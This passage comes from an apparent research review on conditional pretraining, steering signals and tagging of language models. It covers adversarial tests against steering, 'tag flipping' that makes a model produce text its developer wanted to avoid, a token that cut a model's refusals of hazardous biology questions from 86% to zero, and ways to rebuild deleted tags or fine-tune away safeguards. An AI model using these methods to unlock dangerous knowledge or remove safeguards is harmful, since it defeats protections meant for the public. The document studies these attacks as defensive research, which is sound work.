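In training, the signal comes from the segment that the decoder is about to predict. At generation that segment does not exist yet. Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the decoder a second task. At the end of each segment, it estimates for each of the 844 units how likely the unit is to be active in the next one. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

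where the first term is the usual next-token loss, given the signal, and the second measures the errors in these estimates. During generation, the units with the highest estimates become "on" and those with the lowest become "off" for the next segment. Castillo and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it lets Mancelle work as an ordinary model when nobody supplies a signal. MeCo needed a cooldown for the same purpose.

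Self-conditioning gives the model no new information about the continuation, because the predicted signal depends only on the text so far. The lowest loss the model could reach is therefore the same as without a signal. But when the researchers gave an older version of the 3-billion model the real features of the text it was about to write, it answered 92% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 55% for the finished model using its own predictions. The real features leak the answer, so the 92% shows only that the decoder relies heavily on the signal.

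Self-conditioning also lets the text influence the signal again, because the decoder predicts the next signal from the text and passes that prediction to the encoder. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could write text that manipulates these predictions, though they expect this to require access to the model's parameters.

### From a sentence to a signal

To steer the model, someone has to express a target in units. The more laborious way to do this starts from 144 short texts for each concept, half of which express it. Mancelle (2026) averages the features of each half and subtracts one average from the other.

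The easier method needs only a one-sentence description of the concept. A sentence-embedding model, which represents sentences with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, compares this description with the description of every unit. The scores are then centred and rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that the least related units count as "off". Without further correction, these scores had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the signals computed from example texts, where 1 means identical direction. A small network, trained once on other concepts, corrects the scores and raises the similarity to 0.41.

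The correction matters less for steering than those figures suggest. On a scale from 0 to 2, concept expression scored 1.10 with signals from the raw scores and 1.14 with corrected signals. The correction also raised fluency from 0.83 to 0.93.

Describing the absence of a concept moved the model towards that concept, presumably because the description still mentions it. Computing the signal for the concept and reversing its sign did work. A developer who wants less violence should therefore compute the signal for violence and reverse it, which is easy to get wrong.

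### Steering strength, instruction following and fluency

The tests use AxBench, a public benchmark for steering. Each of 100 concepts, such as rental services or loans and mortgages, comes with ten unrelated instructions. The reply should follow the instruction and bring in the concept. GPT-5.6 Luna rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it brings in the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Unsteered replies score about 0.3 on the concept.

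When Mancelle-3B was steered towards loans and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it compared the price to "the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". It also wrote that the beef typically comes from Argentina, although Kobe beef is Japanese.

Mancelle learned this kind of reply in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. About 361,000 of its 1.25 million fine-tuning conversations contain replies that GPT-4.1 mini wrote around a random concept without naming it. The researchers preferred GPT-4.1 mini to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna because the older model's themed replies changed the measured features more.

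Castillo and colleagues mainly compared Mancelle with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size and amount of pretraining, which they gave the same fine-tuning without the steered conversations. They trained two other versions of Pythia with the steered conversations included, writing the concept into the prompt as either a request or a list of Mancelle's units with levels. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, both of which had at least 20 times as much pretraining.

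| Model | How the concept reaches the model | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Signal from example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Signal from one sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Request in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Change to its activations | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on steered conversations | Request in the prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
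| Pythia-2.8B, trained on steered conversations | List of units in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Request in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Request in the prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Mancelle steers about as strongly as prompting steers the two better-trained models, but its text is clearly less fluent. Its 0.12 lead over Qwen is within the noise. Changing Pythia's activations achieves a high concept score only by destroying the text.

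Steering was strongest in Pythia after it was fine-tuned on the steered conversations and given a plain request in the prompt. Castillo and colleagues think this comparison unfairly favours Pythia, because it saw the same form of request in training and in the test, while Mancelle's test signals came from a different source than its training signals. But a developer would naturally use the same kind of request in training and deployment. For steering alone, fine-tuning an ordinary model seems at least as good as pretraining a special one, so the case for the separate channel depends on robustness.

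The ratings are rough. Three people rated 150 replies and gave the same concept rating as GPT-5.6 Luna 60% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (54%). They were more generous than GPT-5.6 Luna on fluency, giving the top mark 88 times, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave a score of 1 in 73 of those cases. Mancelle's fluency scores may therefore understate how fluent the text seems to a reader.

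Mancelle's steering strength ranges from 0 to 6. At 0 the model uses its own predicted signal, at 6 it uses only the signal for the concept, and in between it uses a blend. The concept score rises from 0.27 at strength 0 to only 0.37 at 3, then reaches 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Blending therefore has little effect until the concept signal makes up nearly all of the blend.

### What the adversary could control

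The robustness tests measure whether an adversary can remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply usable. The table gives concept scores before and after the attack, averaged over 50 concepts. Mancelle's signal comes from example texts, Pythia is the version trained to follow a request, and Qwen is only prompted.

| What the adversary could control | Mancelle-3B | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
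|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the user's instruction, revised up to eight times after seeing replies | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.24 → 0.32 |
| The same text, written by a model trained against each concept | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.22 → 0.27 |
| Four input vectors that are mixtures of real tokens, with access to the parameters | 1.36 → 1.24 | 1.68 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.63 |
| Four arbitrary input vectors, with access to the parameters | 1.30 → 1.06 | 1.66 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

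Mancelle lost the least of its score in every row. The trained Pythia model still ended higher under the first adversary because it started higher, but it fell behind Mancelle as the adversary gained more control. Mancelle was about as robust when the signal was made from one sentence, keeping between 81% and 98% of its score.

Castillo and colleagues report that prompted Qwen kept 26% of its concept score in the first test. Unsteered Qwen scores 0.29, so a score of 0.32 means the adversary removed almost all of the steering.

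That result needs some care, however, because the steering request and the adversary's contrary request were both in the user's turn, with the adversary's second. For example, one adversarial text told the model to avoid all proper nouns after the steering request had asked for them. A model that obeys the later of two requests from the same user is arguably behaving correctly. Developers can also put steering requests in a system message, which sets the rules for a conversation, and train models to give it priority. The researchers discuss work of that kind but did not test it, and it would have been a stronger baseline than a request in the user's turn.

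Every test on Mancelle used steering strength 6. At that setting the signal for the reply depends only on the concept, so self-conditioning could not affect it. The tests therefore show that the decoder keeps following a fixed signal when the text contains arguments against it. They do not show whether an adversary could distort the model's own predictions when nobody supplies a signal or when the signal is a blend.

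An adversary who could edit the model's internal state did much better. Each of Mancelle's tokens also adds vectors to 14 of the decoder's layers, and when the adversary could set those vectors freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. In another test, the adversary could subtract a direction for the concept from the activations, as long as fluency stayed above 80% of its original level. This removed up to 39% of Mancelle's concept score but only 11% of prompted Qwen's. A separate channel protects no better than ordinary steering against this kind of adversary.

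None of the tests involved harmful requests. The adversary tried to remove a theme, such as rental services, from a harmless answer, and the paper reports no attack success rate to compare with SafeLM's. Mancelle (2026) did not test whether a signal that turns violence "off" would hold up against a determined request for violent instructions.

### The 400-million-parameter comparison

Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in pretraining text, tokenizer and architecture, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two ordinary models with the same data and recipe as Mancelle-400M. One has 399 million parameters, close to Mancelle-400M's 412 million. The other has 286 million and is identical to Mancelle-400M with the encoder and cross-attention removed.

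Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for concept, 1.53 for following instructions and 0.85 for fluency. The best fluent method on the 399-million-parameter model, a small fine-tuning run for each concept, scored 0.93, 1.63 and 0.98 on the same measures. Asking for the concept in that model's prompt scored 0.76, 1.60 and 0.89. After the four kinds of attack in the table above, Mancelle-400M's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, compared with at most 0.83 for the 399-million-parameter model. The smaller control gave similar results.

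This is better evidence that Mancelle's pretraining matters, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the separate channel. That would take a model pretrained on the same spliced text, with the same 844 kinds of tag written into the text stream. The closest model in the paper is the Pythia model that reads a list of units in its prompt, but it saw the tags only in fine-tuning. So some of Mancelle's robustness could come from the rich tags or from seeing them in pretraining, and moving the tags out of the text might matter less than the design suggests.

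### Capability

The 400-million comparison also shows a drawback. The table gives the share of correct answers on ARC-Easy, HumanEval and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 55.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 59.6% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.2% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| Mancelle-400M | 23.4% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary model, 399M | 35.8% | 30.0% | 10.4% |
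| Ordinary model, 286M | 37.4% | 29.0% | 11.0% |

Castillo and colleagues call the larger model's shortfall against Pythia minor and attribute it to repeated data, since Mancelle-3B was trained on its corpus nearly ten times over. Repetition cannot explain the gap at the smaller size, because the ordinary models there were trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. Mancelle-400M did no better than guessing on the two multiple-choice tests and scored lower than even the model with 126 million fewer parameters.

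A likelier cause is the mismatch between training and use. The decoder always receives true features in pretraining, but in use it receives its own predictions, and a wrong prediction can mislead it in a way that can't happen in an ordinary model. The gap is much smaller at 3 billion parameters, so better predictions in larger models may close it. However, the larger model also had a different set of units, and nobody has trained one above that size.

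### Labels and features from another model

The researchers repeated the data because labelling it takes a lot of compute. Running Gemma over the 54 billion tokens of the larger corpus took 5% to 10% of the compute budget. Labelling enough new text to train for the same length without repetition would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining.

As with the topics that a language model wrote for the MeCo experiments, this share would shrink for a larger model, and developers can reuse the labels. Someone replying to an online post about Korbak and colleagues' method had already pointed out in 2023 that labels can be reused. Castillo and colleagues have published their feature data.

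Because Mancelle reuses Gemma's features, the signals can express only what one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model represents, minus the three quarters of features that filtering discarded. A developer can control a subtle property, such as whether a text is deceptive, only if some combination of the 844 units captures it. A frontier model might well represent distinctions that Gemma does not, and the signals would then be cruder than the model's own representation of the text.

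No independent group appears to have reproduced the results. Castillo and colleagues have released the finished 3-billion-parameter model and a version of their code, so others can at least repeat the steering tests without pretraining a model themselves. The one-way connection keeps the text from changing the signal, but anyone who downloads the model also gets the encoder and can set the 844 units as they like.

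## Tag flipping: asking for the undesirable class

Mancelle's public encoder exposes the main hazard of conditional pretraining. A model can avoid toxic text on request because it has learned to distinguish it from other text, but it has also learned to write both kinds, and the tag selects which one it produces. In tag flipping, someone supplies the undesirable tag, or removes the desirable one, to get the text the developer wanted to avoid.

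Korbak and colleagues compare their method to the decision transformer, a technique from robot control. It trains a model on actions labelled with the reward they led to, then prompts the model for high-reward actions. The same model can be prompted for low-reward actions just as easily.

### What the "bad" class contains

In the worked example, the scorer catches 18,000 of the 20,000 toxic segments and wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 clean ones. The "bad" class has 67,000 segments, and 27% of them are toxic, compared with 2% of the whole corpus and 0.21% of the "good" class. An ideal model asked for "bad" text would write toxic segments about 13 times as often as an untagged model.

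With π as the toxic share of the corpus, r as the share of toxic text caught and f as the share of clean text wrongly flagged, the toxic share of the "bad" class is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows what happens to both classes when the scorer changes, for a corpus that is 2% toxic.

| Scorer | Toxic text caught | Clean text wrongly flagged | Toxic share of "good" | Toxic share of "bad" |
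|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 0.21% | 27% |
| Fewer misses | 99% | 5% | 0.02% | 29% |
| Fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 0.21% | 65% |
| Fewer of both | 99% | 1% | 0.02% | 67% |
| Perspective API | 55% | 5% | 0.96% | 18% |
| HarmFormer | 84% | 21% | 0.41% | 8% |

A scorer that misses less undesirable text and raises fewer false alarms makes the "good" class cleaner and the "bad" class more concentrated. The concentration of the "bad" class depends mostly on false alarms, which have the side benefit of diluting the class an abuser would ask for. Korbak and colleagues set such a strict threshold that their "bad" class probably consisted mostly of harmless sentences. NVIDIA's toxic tag marked a much narrower class.

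### Who can set the tag

The danger of tag flipping depends on who controls the model's input. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, users send text and the developer's software adds the tag. Google offered PaLM 2, with its toxicity tokens, only through its own services. To flip a tag there, someone would have to break into the software, abuse insider access or find a configuration mistake. Ordinary users can still write prompts that try to counteract the tag.

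This separation weakens when users can write something the model reads as a tag. A metadata prefix looks the same to the model whether the developer's software or a user wrote it. Typing the name of a control token produces the actual token only if the software converts the name into it. The developer controls this conversion but may overlook it.

When a model's weights are public, whoever runs it chooses everything that comes before the prompt. They can also remove restrictions on generation, such as the zero probability that Korbak and colleagues gave the "bad" token. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily disable any safeguard outside the model itself. The developer can't take back the copies or monitor how people use them.

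Removing the desirable tag has a smaller effect than supplying the undesirable one. Removal returns the model to roughly ordinary behaviour, as it did in NVIDIA's experiments.

### When the context selects the class

A model that has learned to predict its tags may also write the "bad" tag itself, without being prompted to, and so end up in the undesirable class. In the worked example, 6.7% of segments have this tag. If the model wrote tags independently at that rate, a text of 20 segments would have a 75% chance of containing at least one "bad" tag. Real tags cluster, so fewer texts would contain one, but those texts would contain more of them. A developer can prevent the model from writing the tag by blocking its token during generation.

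Blocking the token doesn't stop the model from inferring the class from the context. The context can outweigh even a desirable tag that stays in place, because the scorer that assigned the tags made mistakes. In the worked example, the "good" tag divides the odds that a segment is toxic by 9.5. One sentence that is ten times likelier in toxic text than in clean text cancels this reduction and returns the toxic share to about 2%, assuming the scorer's mistakes are independent of that sentence. A user could easily write such a sentence while reporting or quoting abuse.

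Castillo and colleagues describe the same mixing of instructions and data as the cause of both jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and unintended drift during a long conversation. They use the term "context momentum" for cases where the most likely next token conflicts with the most aligned one.

### What researchers have measured

Few researchers have measured what a model writes under its undesirable tag, and in most adversarial tests the researchers controlled the tag, not the adversary.

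| System | What was measured under the undesirable tag | Who set the tag in tests against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Attitude towards people under two forum codes | No such tests |
| NVIDIA's MEDA and INST | Apparently nothing | No such tests |
| "Good" and "bad" tokens | Nothing in the main results | The researchers, who always chose "good" |
| MeCo | Accuracy on quiz questions under 4chan's address | No such tests |
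| SafeLM | Nothing in the main results | The researchers, who used it only to reject text |
| Mancelle | Harmless themes such as loans | The researchers, except when the adversary could edit the model's internal state |

For CTRL, the *BOLD* results suggest that choosing a less reputable source has a modest effect on average. Neither forum was known for abuse, though, so the results are weak evidence about the worst sources in the corpus. MeCo's quiz scores don't measure toxicity.

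Korbak and colleagues concluded that an attacker who sees only the model's output can still exploit its weaknesses, even when the prompt always starts with the "good" tag. If the tag were "bad", the attacker wouldn't need to overcome it.

The warning token that Maini and colleagues used in SafeLM can in principle be flipped too. The token never appeared in safe training text, so an ideal model would treat a single occurrence as proof that the text belongs to the flagged class. It would then predict the kind of text the scorers had flagged, including text they flagged by mistake.

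A developer who steers Mancelle away from violence by reversing the signal for it can also use the original signal to ask for violence. How violent the text would become is unknown. Mancelle was trained mostly on educational web pages, so its training data may include fewer harmful examples than general web text does.

### A flip measured on dangerous knowledge

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) of NAVER measured the effect of supplying the undesirable tag. They continued pretraining finished models on 5,000 biology documents and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. They put a special token before the 40.5% of sentences in the biology documents that most resembled descriptions of hazardous laboratory work.

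They then fine-tuned the models on questions about the same material. The models learned to refuse these questions unless the token came directly before the answer, in which case they gave the hazardous answer. In ordinary use, the developer leaves the token out.

The test used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly, with the share refused in brackets. The original models refused at most 2% of the questions.

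| Model | Original model | Trained, token absent | Trained, token supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 10.1% (86.3%) | 80.4% (0.0%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 17.6% (78.1%) | 70.7% (2.3%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 9.9% (85.0%) | 72.9% (0.2%) |

One token removed nearly all of the protection, but it exposed no more knowledge than the original models had, to within three points. The flip was easy because Lee and colleagues had trained the models to answer when the token was present. Conditional pretraining only shows the model which text goes with which tag. If a developer then trained the model to refuse regardless of the tag, some refusals might survive a flip.

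To see what the token does inside the network, they compared the scores that a late layer of Qwen assigned to next words with and without it. The token lowered the score for "Sorry" by 5.5, which divides its odds by about 245 if nothing else changes, and raised the score for "virus". When they used the token only in fine-tuning, without marking sentences during continued pretraining, it still lowered the scores for refusal words but no longer raised those for words about hazardous subjects. Apparently, fine-tuning alone was enough to teach the model to suppress refusals when the token was present, while the marked sentences taught it to associate the token with hazardous subjects.

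They also tested users who type the token into their question. The typed token didn't unlock hazardous answers, and Qwen refused 88.8% of the hazardous questions, slightly more than without it. The token probably failed because the models had learned to answer when it stood at the start of their own reply, where users can't write. The typed token also made Llama refuse 99% of general-knowledge questions. The protection against typed tokens depends on a conversation with separate turns. A model that only continues text has no position reserved for its own writing, so the result doesn't carry over to a web address or a toxicity score at the start of a document.

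In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%, training five models at each of five levels. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge, as measured with the token supplied, were better at refusing dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones about viruses. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.54 across 24 models. If the relationship holds in general, a developer who wants precise refusals has to leave dangerous knowledge in the model, where someone can elicit it by flipping the tag.

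### Does tagging add risk?

Researchers who steer models after training have acknowledged a similar problem for years. *DExperts* (2021) says that any controllable method for reducing toxicity "runs the risk of dual use", and gives extremist text as an example. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) concedes that anyone could "trivially" use its method to increase toxicity, but argues that this adds little risk because other control methods already make it possible.

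According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the concern applies to every method that steers a model by changing its activations. According to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), reversing the method's direction would produce toxic text, but this probably wouldn't be useful to an abuser when the model only continues text.

The case against tags is that they make undesirable text easy to request. The user doesn't need a clever prompt, training data or any equipment beyond what it takes to run the model. The developer may also find the request hard to override. Mancelle kept most of its steering effect when an adversary controlled only the text. If an abuser set the signal and the developer could only write rules into the prompt, the same robustness would help the abuser.

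An ordinary model has learned from the same text and can write it too. In the worked example, the "bad" tag multiplies the odds that a segment is toxic by r/f, which is 0.9/0.05, or 18, while two ordinary sentences in the Reddit example at the start multiplied the odds of the undesirable class by 100. Someone with a toxicity classifier could also generate text from an untagged model and keep what the classifier flags. Collecting 1,000 toxic segments this way would take about 50,000 attempts, compared with about 3,700 under the "bad" tag. The tag saves computing time, but a small model needs little of it to generate either amount.

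The comparison with an untreated model is too simple, because most models people use have gone through post-training and refuse many such requests. But Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

The reply is convincing for insults and hateful text from an open-weight model. The tag mainly helps people who couldn't fine-tune a model themselves, and many of them could instead download one that someone else has already modified.

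The reply is weaker for dangerous technical knowledge, because the developer could have filtered it out. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that filtering out a whole scientific field can give durable protection against later tampering, while filtering out toxic text doesn't. A developer who tags dangerous biology instead of filtering it out, and then publishes the weights, may therefore give up much more protection than one who tags insults.

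Users usually can't freely fine-tune a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so a leaked tag should be compared with prompts alone. It could matter a great deal, because in Lee and colleagues' test the tag reduced Qwen's refusal rate from 86% to zero, which few prompts would do so reliably.

No published experiment seems to directly compare these three ways of eliciting undesirable text. A direct comparison would measure the same model's output under the undesirable tag, after a hostile prompt and after a short round of fine-tuning, and record the effort each required.

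### Legitimate uses of the undesirable class

Developers who build toxicity classifiers need many toxic examples, which are rare in ordinary text. With the "bad" tag, people would have to read only about a thirteenth as many segments to find them.

These examples would be a poor test of how much bad text the original scorer misses, because the model saw that kind of text tagged "good" in training. The "bad" class is better for finding false alarms, since 73% of its segments are clean text that the scorer wrongly flagged. A developer could have people label these segments and use the labels to correct the scorer.

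The undesirable class can also help a model avoid undesirable text. SafeLM's search does this by rejecting continuations that make the warning token likely. The DExperts method reweights a model's predictions using one model trained on desirable text and another trained on undesirable text. A tagged model could supply both predictions itself:

$$\tilde{p}(x_t) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{good}) \left( \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{good})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{bad})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

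Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.2% under "good" and 3% under "bad". Setting α = 1 lowers its probability to about 0.013% before rescaling, while a word equally likely under both tags keeps its probability. This comparison requires a model that has learned the "bad" class.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the token could also be useful in services for vetted experts. Without the token, Qwen refused 20% of ordinary biology questions and 25% of questions about viruses from MMLU, a general knowledge test. With the token, it refused none, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 85% on biology and from 45% to 54% on viruses. A provider could supply the token for researchers whose identity it had checked, so that they could get answers to harmless questions that the public version refuses. They would also get answers to dangerous questions, so the provider would have to trust them with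 that information.

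## Protecting a model whose tags can be flipped

The easiest way to protect against tag flipping is to stop users from supplying the undesirable tag. This works as long as the developer runs the model. Once people can download the weights, the developer has to change what the model contains, either during or after pretraining. Doing so during pretraining has worked better so far.

### Blocking the tag at the interface

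If a user types the name of a control token, the developer's software can split it into ordinary word pieces that have no special meaning. The software can also put the desirable tag before every prompt and stop the model from generating the undesirable one. None of this requires retraining or much computation.

Metadata prefixes are harder to block because they consist of ordinary text. A rule against web addresses would also block users who paste in a web page, and no list could cover every address, since these models also respond to invented ones. A developer could instead tag each site with a random string and keep the list secret. Gao and colleagues used random strings this way in one experiment, but they did not test them as a protection.

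Even with blocking, a prompt that resembles undesirable text can outweigh the desirable tag, and blocking stops working once the developer publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, but that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

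### Deleting the tag from the finished model

A developer could delete the tag before publishing the weights. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the developer can overwrite the embedding of the "bad" token with zeros. This works only for control tokens, because a web address is made of tokens that also appear in ordinary text, and zeroing their embeddings would damage the model's processing of that text.

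Deletion removes the name of the class, but the rest of the network still contains what it learned about the class. Someone with the weights can search for a replacement by collecting some undesirable texts $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and finding the vector v that makes them most probable:

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(x_j \mid v)$$

Korbak and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 design, in which v has 768 numbers and the whole model has 124 million parameters. The search should therefore need far less text and computation than retraining the model. In Castillo and colleagues' tests, four optimised vectors removed most of the steering from a fine-tuned Pythia model.

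Deletion can also remove a protection. SafeLM's search rejects continuations that make the warning token likely, which is impossible without the token.

A cooldown doesn't erase the class either, since web addresses still steered MeCo's model after it.

A developer could also train the finished model to ignore the "bad" token, for example by putting it in front of clean text. But attackers have easily undone safeguards added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently been enough.

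### Filtering the most dangerous text and tagging the rest

A developer can also remove the most dangerous text before pretraining and tag only what remains. In the worked example, suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 toxic segments contain dangerous instructions. If the scorer tags 90% of these "bad", they make up 900 of the 67,000 segments in that class, or 1.3%. If a filter first removes 95% of the dangerous segments, only 45 end up in the class, or 0.07%. Flipping the tag would then produce dangerous instructions about a twentieth as often, and the model would have had far fewer examples to learn the facts from.

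O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the filtering half of this plan. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They trained no tagged models, so the case for combining filtering with tagging is an inference.

Their filter first searched documents for words from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist biology papers. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these words, which was 8.4% of the main corpus. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training and cleared almost half of them. The whole procedure used less than 1% as much computation as training.

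O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used to test their token. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien's team removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the two filtered models got 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing gets 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's lead over guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On MMLU, the mildly filtered model scored 44.7%, compared with 45.7% without filtering.

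Next, the team simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the specialist papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly lost its effect when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change.

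The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the need for good training data might. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

Filtering has several costs:

- It removes harmless text. The keyword list alone would have dropped 9.4% of the documents in the last part of training, compared with 5.0% after the classifier's check.
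- It does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when they could read a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.
- The developer can't unlock the knowledge for vetted experts with a tag, because the model doesn't have it.

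O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way around the last problem for a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer could give the model access to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking. The model's ability to use information from the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be useful.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A filter misses some documents, and a model can also learn about a subject from related text that the filter keeps. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. The paper uses medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models learn enough medicine for the effect to be measurable.

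Researchers removed the 20% of their corpus that a classifier rated most medical and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, changing the parameters to make that text less probable. They kept separate running averages for the two kinds of step. When the two kinds shared averages instead, the damage spread far more to biology, and most of the apparent extra loss on medicine vanished after a few steps of fine-tuning.

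The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU suppresses knowledge of a subject after pretraining by pushing the network's activations on that subject towards a random direction.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
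|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grows with model size, while RMU barely improves on filtering at any size. The largest model became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to preserve. Its loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone. Its loss on general text hardly changed.

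2.09 million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the attack eventually undid every method they tested. They also pretrained each model only once and did not test truly hazardous subjects. On medical questions, rather than medical papers, a filter that removes single tokens had caught up with suppression by the end of a longer attack.

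Suppressing a class of text by gradient ascent conflicts with tagging it, because gradient ascent trains the model to write that text badly and tagging trains it to write the text well when the tag is present. A developer could use both methods in one model, but only on different classes of text, for instance by suppressing weapons biology and tagging insults.

### Confining the class to a removable part

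Another approach lets the model learn from the undesirable text but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can later delete. Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. In ordinary training, every text can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that text about a chosen subject mainly updates a part of the network set aside for it.

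Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a simpler version. They reserved some of the network's units for biology and trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved units. For text labelled as something else, they switched those units off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label was processed normally and could change any part of the network. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

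The method needed 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. An attacker had to fine-tune on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the unmodified model's performance on the subject. The attacker needed 85 or 92 million tokens after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and only 13 million after RMU.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those from EPFL, where 0.1 million tokens undid filtering, or with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still resisted after 305 million. The studies defined recovery differently and used different models and subjects. A model may also predict PubMed papers well partly because it has learned their wording and format, which it can do quickly. Each study's results can be used to rank methods against one another, but none gives a general estimate of how many tokens it takes to undo filtering.

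Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Once the reserved units have specialised in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly updates those units too. Shilov and colleagues call this self-reinforcing localisation. In a test with English and Spanish stories, their method removed Spanish better than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text had no label. This could matter for tagging, because scorers miss some of the text they should tag.

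### Separate modules for separate subjects

A developer may want to remove several subjects from the public model but still offer them to selected users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a network to do this and called the method GRAM. Most of the researchers were from AE Studio, and two were from Anthropic.

In a standard network, every layer has a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

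$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Training on a sensitive text switches on the module for its subject and always updates that module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time (half in the main experiment). Training on ordinary text occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are active. The developer removes a subject by leaving its module off.

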